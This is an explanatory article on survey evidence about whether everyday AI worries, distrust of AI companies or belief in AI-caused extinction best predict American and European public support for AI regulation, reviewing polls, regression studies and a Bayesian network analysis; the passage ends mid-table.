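# Do worries about jobs, misinformation, privacy and tech companies predict support for AI regulation better than belief in extinction?

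## What it means for a worry to predict support for AI regulation

AI regulation means government rules on how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most Americans want more of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September 2026, found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the same survey, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

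Several worries might distinguish people who want AI regulation from people who don't. One is concern about everyday harms, meaning harms short of extinction that people can picture in ordinary life, such as job loss, misinformation and loss of privacy. Others are distrust of the firms building AI and the belief that AI could end humanity. A general unease about AI may also cause all of these, in which case the specific worries would be effects of that unease rather than separate causes of support for regulation.

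If support for AI regulation rests on worries about everyday harms, it may persist among people who dismiss the risk of extinction, and a convincing rebuttal of the extinction argument would reduce it little. The same rebuttal could reduce support a lot if it rests on fear of extinction. People's worries may also affect which laws they want. A truck driver who expects to lose work to self-driving trucks has an obvious reason to want job protections, but no special reason to want safety tests on the most powerful models. There is some evidence that worries affect policy preferences in this way. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that people worried about automation tend to favour measures such as longer unemployment benefits, but are not much keener than others on education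 and retraining.

### Common, predictive, causal

The claims that a worry is common, that it predicts support for regulation, and that it causes that support each need different evidence. Commentary on AI polls tends to conflate them.

A topline, the share of all respondents who gave each answer to one question, shows how common a worry is. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Nearly all news coverage of AI opinion consists of toplines, but they are a poor guide to what drives support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government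 to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to prioritise protecting the workforce. Advocates of either cause could cite those numbers as evidence of public support. A worry that everyone shared could not distinguish supporters of regulation from opponents, because both would have it.

Saying that a worry predicts support for AI regulation means only that knowing whether someone has the worry improves a guess about their view of regulation. The simplest way to check this is a cross-tab, a table that shows answers to one question separately for groups defined by another. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, includes a cross-tab of views on regulation by outlook on AI. Overall, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 43% among people who expected AI's impact on the country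 to be very positive, 47% among the somewhat positive, 57% among those expecting good and bad in equal measure, 79% among the somewhat negative and 83% among the very negative. Only 84 respondents were very positive, so their 43% could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, but sampling error of that size can't explain the 40-point gap between them and the very negative.

An outlook on AI's overall impact could reflect fear for jobs, fear of extinction or plain dislike of the technology. Breakdowns of support by specific worry are rarer. The tables in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, break answers down by party, sex, education, generation, income and, for some questions, knowledge of AI. They show that 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but not how people worried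 about their jobs answered. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) grouped respondents in its June and July wave by party, AI use and age.

Party loyalty could explain some of the link between outlook and support for regulation. In Annenberg's first wave, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say there is "too little" regulation (77% against 53%), and also more likely to expect a negative impact from AI (47% against 35%). Controlling for party means comparing pessimists with optimists within each party. Annenberg's tables don't make that comparison, but they allow a rough estimate. If outlook made no difference within any party, pessimists would favour regulation more than optimists only because a larger share of them are Democrats. On the sample counts, that would produce a gap of about 5 points. The actual gap is about 35 points, so party explains only a small part of it.

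Controlling for ideology matters more than it used to when testing whether worries about extinction predict support for AI regulation. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Leaving out ideology would probably have made little difference in 2023, but an analysis that does so today could attribute support to extinction worries when it comes from being liberal.

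Regression is a statistical model that extends the idea to many variables. It estimates how an outcome varies with each predictor while the others are held constant. For example, a survey might measure support for a licensing law on a seven-point scale, along with distrust of AI companies, worry about jobs, age and party. A regression might find that each extra point of distrust goes with 0.4 points more support among people of the same age and party who worry equally about jobs.

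Those raw numbers are hard to compare across predictors because the scales differ. Distrust may run over four steps, while an extinction estimate (how likely a respondent says it is that AI will cause human extinction) may run from 0 to 100. Researchers therefore often report a standardised coefficient, which is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in a predictor. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If distrust had a standardised coefficient of 0.30 and the extinction estimate had one of 0.10, distrust would be the stronger predictor in that sample. If the standard deviation of the support scale were 1.5 points, 0.30 would equal 0.45 points. Standardised coefficients depend on how much people in the sample differ, and when two worries usually occur in the same people, it may be hard to estimate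 how strongly each one predicts support on its own.

None of this establishes that a worry causes support. Someone who already wants technology companies reined in may adopt worries about AI as reasons for that view, and a cross-tab can't distinguish that person from someone the worry persuaded. Controls help only with the alternative explanations that a survey measures. An experiment tests causation more directly by raising one worry in a randomly chosen group and checking whether support changes. Prediction is enough for a campaign that wants to find likely supporters, but a campaign that wants to create supporters by talking about a worry needs that worry to cause support.

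### What 73% and 86% leave open

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and 86% back safety standards. The two may be related, but these overall figures don't show whether concern predicts support. If every concerned person backs standards, they supply 73 of the 86 points of support, and the other 27% of adults supply the remaining 13. Support among that 27% is then 13/27, or 48%, which is 52 points lower than among the concerned.

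Suppose instead that everyone outside the concerned group backs standards. They supply 27 points of total support, so the concerned supply the other 59, and support among the concerned is 59/73, or 81%. The gap is now minus 19 points, so people who worry about human survival are *less* likely than other people to want standards, even though the two headline percentages have not changed.

Everything turns on one unpublished number, the share of all adults who are both concerned and supportive. Call it x, in percentage points. The gap in support is then

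gap = x/73 − (86 − x)/27

and x can lie anywhere from 59 to 73. If concern and support had nothing to do with each other, x would be about 63 and the gap would be zero. Each point added to x widens the gap by about 5 points, so even a small error in guessing the overlap makes a large error in the answer.

The same arithmetic works for the other worries in the poll.

| Answer in the September poll | Share of adults | Largest possible gap in support for standards | Smallest possible gap |
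|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | +52 points | −19 points |
| Little or no trust in leaders of AI companies | 74% | +54 points | −19 points |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% | +30 points | −26 points |

Fear for human survival and distrust of AI companies have almost identical ranges, so these toplines don't support one explanation over the other. The ceiling for daily harm is lower because fewer people gave that answer, so it isn't evidence against the everyday-harms view. With overall support at 86%, the 47% who did not expect more harm than good must include many supporters.

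A large negative gap is hard to believe because support rises steeply with pessimism in the Annenberg survey. But this is an inference from a different survey with different questions, and it doesn't show which worry is responsible for the rise.

The bounds also depend on how one treats people who didn't answer. The 27% in the example combines 25% who said they were not concerned with 2% who gave no answer. On standards, 9% were opposed and 5% gave no answer. Comparing the concerned only with those who said they were not concerned widens the range to between minus 19 and plus 56 points. The range is narrower for opposition than for support. The unconcerned could be anywhere from 12 points less likely to 36 points more likely than the concerned to oppose standards.

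Non-answers can be a much bigger problem on other questions. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 74% said no, 13% said yes and 13% didn't know or didn't answer. The Annenberg survey, conducted at about the same time, offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount". In that survey, 65% chose "too little", 26% chose "about the right amount" and just 1% were unsure. Quinnipiac used telephone interviewers and Annenberg used an online panel, which may account for some of the difference. But a middle option also gives people with no strong view an answer they can choose.

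Quinnipiac's release describes concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is weaker than a belief that they probably will. Only 38% were very concerned, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. If only the very concerned were counted as "concerned", the gap in support could be anywhere from minus 37 to plus 23 points. The phrase also doesn't specify that the danger is AI acting on its own. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

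Supporting a rule that might slow AI development is different from supporting slowdown measures, meaning policies that pause, slow or ban it. Respondents backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", so they accepted a possible delay. Quinnipiac asked about pace separately, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

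News reports can blur these distinctions. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the survey, described a potential threat to human survival as "an existential threat to humanity". The article does acknowledge that, although 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, it is unclear how people rank that against safety. The survey covered 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. A larger sample would make the overall percentages more precise, but it would not show how answers to different questions overlap.

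### Four ways to ask about extinction

Pollsters ask about extinction in at least four ways. They ask for a percentage, offer a worded scale of likelihood or risk, ask how concerned people are, or compare AI with other threats. Results in 2026 varied widely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters around the start of June in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a mid-September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were concerned. Much of the spread surely comes from the questions, since a person can think extinction unlikely, call the risk moderate and be very concerned about it without contradiction. Opinion may also have shifted over the summer, which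 included a widely reported hack by AI agents in July.

Asking for a percentage can distinguish between people who would give the same worded answer. One respondent who says 1% and another who says 20% might both tick "unlikely", and a regression on the worded answers would treat them as the same. But people have to be willing to put a number on something they may never have thought about in those terms.

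Concern about extinction combines a belief about the world with a feeling about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. While 62% said an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. Age also mattered more for concern about extinction in general than for its perceived likelihood, so a trait can predict one better than the other. Only 43% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. Naming a cause seems to raise concern, though it can't make extinction more likely. These differences make a link between concern about extinction and support for regulation weaker evidence for the extinction view than a link between people's extinction estimates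 and support, since the concern question may partly measure how easily a person worries.

Ranking questions measure how much a threat worries people relative to other threats. AI came fifth of the nine threats in YouGov's poll, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Dreksler and colleagues found that it ranked low on similar lists elsewhere, but warned that the evidence was thin and dated. Someone terrified of everything may rank AI near the bottom and still worry about it more than someone who ranks it first because they are mildly uneasy about AI and calm about the rest.

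Asking voters to name their most important political issues is another kind of ranking, and Jain's results can be used to estimate how the answers relate to belief in extinction. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. The results imply that about 2% did both. AI is therefore a top issue for roughly 7% of voters who think it is likely to end humanity and 5% or 6% of everyone else, a difference small enough that rounding could have produced it.

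## The view that everyday harms drive support

Many people have experienced some of AI's everyday harms, or know someone who has, such as a scam call to a grandparent using a cloned voice, a fake video shared before an election, or an employer that stops hiring junior staff. Nobody has experienced extinction, and many of those who think it possible expect it to be decades away. If people mostly want protection from things they can picture happening to them, worry about jobs, misinformation and privacy should predict support for AI regulation better than belief in extinction does.

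Research on what people fear fits this view fairly well. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, concludes that people are mainly concerned about job displacement, privacy violations and loss of control, and that fewer have existential fears. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that both the public and AI experts are highly concerned about inaccurate information, while job loss worries the public more than it worries experts. When Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, asked people about 16 possible problems with AI, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest.

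People also seem to want rules on the particular thing they fear, since those who worry about automation tend to support several measures besides longer unemployment benefits. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 3,100 Spanish adults in which people more concerned about automation were more in favour of slowing technological change. Their actual risk of losing work to a machine explained little of this preference. In another Spanish survey, concern about automation predicted support for fining firms. A comparison of Britain and Sweden linked such concern to support for restricting automation and compensating people who lose their jobs.

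All of these policies deal with work, though. Dreksler and colleagues also caution that it is still generally unclear how beliefs about AI's risks relate to political behaviour.

### What people rate as most important

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, made an early attempt to rank the public's concerns about AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each respondent saw five of them, picked at random. They estimated the chance that each problem would affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

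Four problems stood out to respondents as both likely and important: data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance, and "digital manipulation" (the use of AI to spread fake or harmful content). They thought a second group was about 7% less likely on average. It included the safety of self-driving cars, biased hiring, unemployment from automation, and AI systems acting against their users' values. They thought a third group, which included a failure of critical AI systems that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, was about 5% less likely than the second.

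This looks like good evidence for the everyday-harms view, at least for privacy and misinformation. Respondents rated unemployment lower than the view would suggest, but the wording may have lowered its rating. The item asked about guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation, so a respondent who feared for jobs but disliked welfare spending could have rated it low. The privacy item did not include such an expensive remedy.

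Zhang and Dafoe point out that mass death would obviously matter more than most of the other problems if it happened, so respondents probably gave it a low rating because they thought it unlikely. In the same survey, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI, 12% expected advanced machine intelligence to have an extremely bad effect, possibly human extinction. A minority of that size can't raise an average very much, but it could include some of the most committed supporters of regulation, which a ranking of averages wouldn't show.

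Ratings varied far more between respondents than between problems. All 13 problems averaged between "somewhat" and "very" important. A respondent's age and background in computing predicted their ratings better than which problem they were rating. Among Americans older than 73, 85% called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated all the problems lower. The groups that worried about privacy tended to worry about the other problems too, so privacy's top ranking doesn't show that it separates supporters of regulation from opponents.

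Later surveys have produced different rankings, which depend heavily on the list respondents see, according to a 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues. In Britain in 2023, people picked up to three of nine risks. Job displacement came first with 45%, followed by the loss of human creativity and problem-solving (35%) and loss of control over AI (34%). Only 23% picked misinformation. In an American poll of registered voters that year, 81% were very or extremely concerned that someone would use AI to hack their personal data, compared with 50% for extinction. A study of almost 15,000 Germans gave no list and let people name the AI issues that concerned them. The ethical issue they raised most often was whether anyone can control AI, ahead of surveillance and privacy. The reviewers decline to say which AI risks people rank highest, because the surveys differ so much in what they list and how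 they ask.

None of these rankings included a measure of support for regulation alongside the worries, so they describe which fears are widespread and stop there.

### Good, harm and extinction in one model

Elsey and Moss (2023), of the American think tank Rethink Priorities, came closer to a direct test in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They ran the survey on 14 April 2023, shortly after some technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. They recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. They adjusted the results to match the American population on characteristics such as age, sex, race, education, income and party.

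They asked about two policies. An estimated 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 21% did not. On the pause, 51% were in favour and 25% against. The survey also measured three beliefs or feelings that might explain those answers:

- **Daily worry.** Respondents said how much they worried, in daily life, about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all.
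- **Extinction.** They rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, on a worded scale. An estimated 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10.
- **Good versus harm.** They said whether AI would do more good or more harm overall. An estimated 48% expected more good and 31% more harm.

If fear for jobs and privacy had produced a 70% majority for a regulator, one might expect more than 28% of people to worry at least a fair amount, so the 28% figure is some evidence against the everyday-harms view. But many people want the FDA to inspect drugs without worrying much about them, and support for an AI regulator may be similar.

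To see which of these predicted support, Elsey and Moss fitted a Bayesian multiple regression for each policy. A Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for each link and how probable they are. The models controlled for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. They treated the AI answers as ordinal, meaning ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. Moving from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely" could therefore change support a lot and the next step up very little, as long as every step changed support in the same direction. To isolate one belief, Elsey and Moss varied it while keeping the other AI answers at their median, and averaged the predictions over demographic groups.

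People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose the FDA-style regulator. Daily worry and belief in extinction both tended to go with support for it, but neither association was robust. Expecting harm, worrying more, and thinking extinction within 50 years more likely all predicted support for the pause. Opposition was especially high among people who clearly expected more good than harm.

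The question about good and harm didn't mention jobs, misinformation or privacy, so the regulator result doesn't show that worries about everyday harms predict support better than belief in extinction does. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction would presumably say that it will do more harm than good, and so would someone who expects it to put people out of work. Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations for a related finding, that expecting harm predicted daily worry better than belief in extinction did. The question may be a "catch-all" for how good or bad people think AI is in general, or harms such as job loss may be more concrete and easier to imagine. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

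The catch-all also biases the comparison against belief in extinction. Suppose this belief makes people expect more harm than good from AI, and therefore support regulation. A model that holds expected harm constant compares only people who gave the same answer about good and harm, so it leaves out this effect and makes the belief look less important than it is. The same would happen with a specific fear about jobs if the survey had measured one.

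Optimism about AI may also affect support for regulation. The clearest finding in both models was that optimists opposed the policies. They may have believed that AI would cure diseases or make them richer, and that a regulator would get in the way. Someone who believed this would have a reason to oppose rules even if they took the everyday harms seriously.

A smaller worry is that people who sign up for paid online studies may connect their beliefs about AI differently from people who don't. Adjusting the sample to match the population's age and education makes the overall percentages more believable, but it can't fully rule out this difference.

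### Does expected benefit matter for regulation?

If expecting good or harm from AI were the best predictor of views on a regulator, people who expect to benefit from AI should generally be less keen on regulation. An earlier and larger study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), found little sign of this. In May 2021, 3,524 American adults answered questions about whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully and have the government regulate it.

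They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions at once. In the model, demographic traits and four general values could affect how much benefit people saw in AI, and all three could affect support for using, managing and regulating it. The four values were individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a general suspicion of new technology.

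Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was a much weaker predictor of support for regulating it. The full model explained 20% of the variance in support for government regulation. That fell only to 19% when the researchers removed the links from perceived benefit to the three policy attitudes, but to 8% when they instead removed the links from the four values. These comparisons are only rough, because removing the benefit links raised the share explained for *using* AI from 47% to 77%, and removing predictors from an ordinary regression can't raise the share explained. But the estimates for the individual links also showed that benefit mattered little for regulation.

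Elsey and Moss found that optimism about AI predicted opposition to a regulator, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that expected benefit hardly mattered. The two results may be compatible. A person can expect large benefits and larger harms, and only a question about the balance would show that. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' 2021 model also held techno-skepticism constant, which Elsey and Moss's model did not. Two of the four statements used to measure techno-skepticism were about worry over where technology is leading and technology being "dangerous and unmanageable", so the measure may have captured much of what Elsey and Moss's respondents expressed as expected harm. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, so people may have had firmer opinions by 2023.

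Some demographic results fit the everyday-harms view less well. Older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to support its use, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. People in analytical jobs, city dwellers and those with higher incomes expected to gain more from AI personally, and they were more likely to want it regulated. If people wanted rules mainly because they expected AI to hurt them, the first groups should have supported regulation more and the second groups less. Attitudes to government probably explain part of this, since people who dislike AI can dislike federal agencies even more.

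The study also roughly tests specific harms. Each member of the public read short descriptions of three out of six uses of AI, with arguments on both sides. The description of automating work mentioned unemployment and inequality, and the one of personalised news and recommendations mentioned privacy and misinformation. Neither use attracted unusual support for regulation. Autonomous weapons were the only one of the six uses that a majority of the public wanted the government to regulate, according to Dreksler and colleagues. Respondents could have singled out weapons for many reasons, but everyday harm is not an obvious one.

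### Models that measure particular harms

A proper test would measure worry about jobs, misinformation and privacy separately, put all three in a model with people's estimates of extinction risk, and see which predicts support for regulation. No published study appears to do this.

Several recent studies come close to testing this view, but they either combine the worries or don't ask about them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans about eight specific concerns, including a threat to their job and scams that use AI to extract personal information, then pooled the answers into a single scale. Pooling was statistically reasonable because the scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, a measure of consistency that approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. But a single scale can't show whether jobs or scams mattered more, and the study's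 main policy question was about support for developing AI, not regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured support for regulation directly, but measured risk with one question about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used general perceptions of risk, along with trust, to predict support for slowing AI down and banning some forms of it.

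*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) comes closest to the missing test. It analyses a German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over from June 2023. Respondents said whether they thought AI would spread more misinformation and whether they feared it would become uncontrollable. They also said whether AI should face legal requirements, and whether the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

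The researchers used a Bayesian network rather than a regression. A Bayesian network is a map of which answers depend directly on which others, and a computer search draws it from the data. If two answers are related only through a third, knowing the first doesn't help predict the second once the third is known. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to find the links that kept appearing.

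In the resulting map, fear of uncontrollable AI was directly linked to views on whether the EU's rules were strict enough, while belief that AI would spread misinformation was linked to those views only through that fear. The published probabilities can be used to calculate how much difference each answer made.

| Statement about AI | "Not strict enough" among those who strongly disagreed | "Not strict enough" among those who strongly agreed |
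|---|---|---|
| I fear it will become uncontrollable | 17% | 48% |
| It will spread more misinformation | 24% | 36% |
| It will make everyday life easier | 39% | 26% |

The gap for misinformation is 12 or 13 points, and in this model all of it arises because people who expect more misinformation are also more likely to fear uncontrollable AI. At face value, this counts against the everyday-harms view, but the wording of the survey gave fear of losing control an advantage. The survey asked whether people were afraid of uncontrollable AI but only whether they expected misinformation to spread, and someone can expect that without being worried. If it had asked whether people *feared* misinformation, the gap might have been wider. Fear of losing control of AI is also different from belief in extinction, since a respondent might have been thinking of chatbots that no company can control.

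Respondents who called AI a risk, or both a risk and an opportunity, explained why in their own words, and the survey team coded the answers. Cremaschi and colleagues grouped these into themes, including job loss and dehumanised work, and privacy, surveillance and misinformation. Mentioning either theme did essentially nothing to predict whether a person wanted legal requirements for AI, and the same was true of mentioning loss of control. However, what someone happens to mention on the phone is a crude measure of worry, and this part of the analysis left out everyone who saw AI purely as an opportunity.

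The bigger problem is that 90% of the whole sample wanted legal requirements, so no worry could have made much difference to support. Based on the published probabilities, support was about 91% among people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI and 88% among those who strongly rejected the idea.

The best predictor of support for legal requirements was the respondent's opinion on whether the EU's AI rules are strict enough. Cremaschi and colleagues put its share of the variance at 32.9%, but recalculating it from their own probabilities gives about 4.5%. The same recalculation reduces the figure for having recently come across AI in the media from 12.3% to 1.7%. Both figures shrink by the same factor, so the order of the predictors is probably still right. But the best predictor is itself an opinion about AI regulation, so it does little to explain where support comes from.

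### A worry that both parties share

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), an April poll of 2,840 registered voters, found that 78% agreed AI would increase unemployment. Agreement was high in every group the pollsters looked at: 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans, 80% of women and 76% of men. Verasight calls this the most consistent finding in the survey.

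Views on regulation varied more. Overall, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI "significantly", 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted little. Among Democrats, 65% wanted significant regulation, compared with 54% of Republicans. It is unclear whether a 7-point difference in expecting job losses can account for this 11-point difference.

Expectations of job losses can account for at most half of the partisan difference in support. In the most favourable case, nobody wants significant regulation unless they expect unemployment to rise. Support would then be 73% (57/78) among people who expect it and zero among everyone else, so seven more people in every hundred expecting job losses would add about 5 points of support. If support differed between the two groups by a more believable 40 points, they would add about 3.

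Among people who voted in the 2024 general election, 59% wanted significant regulation, compared with 50% of those who didn't vote. But 78% of each group expected AI to raise unemployment, so differences in that expectation don't explain the 9-point gap.

Verasight also asked about other industries. More voters wanted significant regulation of AI than of any other industry in the survey except pharmaceuticals, and far fewer wanted it for social media. People have associated social media with misinformation and the misuse of personal data for years. If those two harms were the main reason for wanting AI regulated, it would be odd for so many fewer voters to want the same for social media. Fear for jobs could explain the difference, as could a more general sense that AI is dangerous.

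A defender of the everyday-harms view can reasonably argue that agreement is a crude measure. The 78% who agreed included 35% who agreed strongly and 43% who agreed somewhat, and these two groups might differ a lot. Someone who thinks unemployment will probably rise slightly has less reason to demand rules than someone who expects to lose their own job soon. The group comparisons also don't show how individuals' answers are related. Within each party, the fifth or so of voters who don't expect more unemployment could be much less keen on regulation than the rest. Verasight's report breaks its results down by party, turnout, sex, age and education, but not by people's answers to the other questions.

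People can also expect higher unemployment without fearing for their own jobs. In a 2023 British survey that Dreksler and colleagues describe, 64% expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% were worried about its effect on their own current job. Because personal worry is less common, it can do more to distinguish one person from another.

Personal job worry also follows party lines more closely. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a 2026 survey in which 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, including 50% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans. The sample size of 1,330 adults matches that of Annenberg's first wave, in which Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say there was too little regulation. If worried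 workers within each party were 40 points more likely than others to say so, the 18-point difference in worry would account for about 7 of the 24 points. Personal job worry would then be a respectable predictor but would explain only a minor part of the partisan gap. The 40-point figure is only a guess, and party could be driving the worry if Democrats hear more about AI layoffs from people they trust.

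Differences by education suggest otherwise. In Verasight's poll, 39% of people with no more than a high school education strongly agreed that AI would raise unemployment, against 30% of college graduates. If intense worry about jobs produced support for regulation, we would expect less educated people to support it more. But in 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that analytical workers and people with higher incomes were more likely to want AI regulated. Those groups may feel differently now that AI writes software and drafts contracts. A survey could find out by asking the same people how much they fear for their own work and which AI rules they want.

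## The view that distrust of AI companies drives support

On this view, distrust of AI companies should predict support for regulation better than any particular worry about AI does. One person may expect the companies to misuse personal data, while another expects them to build something that kills everyone. If neither believes the companies will restrain themselves, both have a reason to want the government to restrain them. Someone who takes the same dangers seriously but trusts the companies to handle them has less reason to want regulation.

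Research on other industries lends this view some support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, cites a study in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of rules on gasoline supply, and another in which people who distrusted commercial actors were more supportive of punitive environmental policies. Ordinary people can't inspect a refinery or an AI model, so they may judge the danger by what they think of the people in charge.

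Pollsters often infer from overall survey results that distrust of AI companies drives support for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a June survey of 1,690 adults, Americans trusted the government twice as much as they trusted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to judge whether an AI model is safe. Only 9% thought that AI companies' own proposals for regulation were genuine. Verasight treats the strong support for government regulation as a reflection of these attitudes, but it doesn't report whether the people who distrusted companies were the ones who wanted regulation.

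Distrust alone isn't enough to make someone support a regulator. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes an August 2023 survey in which 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, but only 56% supported a federal agency to do so. At least 26% of voters therefore distrusted the executives without supporting the agency, which is almost a third of those who distrusted them.

### Regulation also takes some faith in government

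People who distrust AI companies might still oppose regulation because they expect the government to do a worse job. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that in February 2026, 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. If people simply wanted whichever institution they trusted more to oversee AI, these figures would not suggest much demand for regulation.

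Democrats have less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI, yet they are more likely to say there is too little regulation. Pew found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI (each group includes people who lean towards the party). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, run at about the same time, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said there was too little regulation. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 51% of Democrats think there is too little regulation and also lack confidence in the government to regulate AI.

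A person may want Congress to pass a law while doubting that the current administration would enforce it. The shift in Pew's figures suggests that many people were thinking of the administration in office when they answered. In 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats, by 70% to 54%. Some people may also have lost confidence in the government because it has done so little about AI. In that case, wanting regulation would cause distrust in government, and a survey could find that people who trust the government are less supportive of regulation.

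Distrust of AI companies has become partisan too. In 2024, about 60% of both Democrats and Republicans lacked confidence in them, but by 2026 the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. This fits the distrust view, since Democrats are also more likely to want more regulation. But the 12-point difference in distrust could account for at most half of the 24-point difference in support, and only if everyone who distrusted the companies wanted more regulation and nobody else did.

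### Slowing and banning AI in the AIMS survey

Bullock and colleagues put trust in companies, trust in government and perceived risk into one model. Their data came from a one-off AI safety supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group, has run since 2021. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 American adults completed the supplement online. The sample matched census figures for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

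Each of the two outcomes is the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Both concern measures to slow AI, not rules such as safety testing.

- **Slowing AI.** Respondents said whether they supported public campaigns to slow AI development, whether they supported government regulation that slows it, and whether they opposed such regulation. Bullock and colleagues reversed the scores for opposition.
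- **Banning advanced AI.** Respondents said whether they supported a ban on developing general AI that is smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that, among people with an opinion, 71% supported regulation that slows AI and 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans.

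The measure of trust in AI companies also averaged three answers. People rated how much they trusted the companies involved in AI systems, then said whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Trust was low, with only 23% believing that creators put safety over profits and 27% believing that they could keep control.

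To measure trust in government, the survey had respondents rate how much they trusted governments as part of the AI system and answer two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A separate measure covered trust in the technology, including chatbots and robots. The perceived-risk index averaged agreement with four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations.

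Bullock and colleagues built their model in three steps. They began with demographic traits, political orientation and how often people encountered AI, which explained 8% of the variance in support for slowing AI and 6% in support for bans. Then they added the three kinds of trust, and finally perceived risk. At each step they estimated the regressions for slowing and banning together, because people who support slowing AI more than the model predicts usually also support bans more than it predicts. The table shows the standardised coefficients before and after they added perceived risk.

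| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Banning advanced AI, without risk | Banning advanced AI, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
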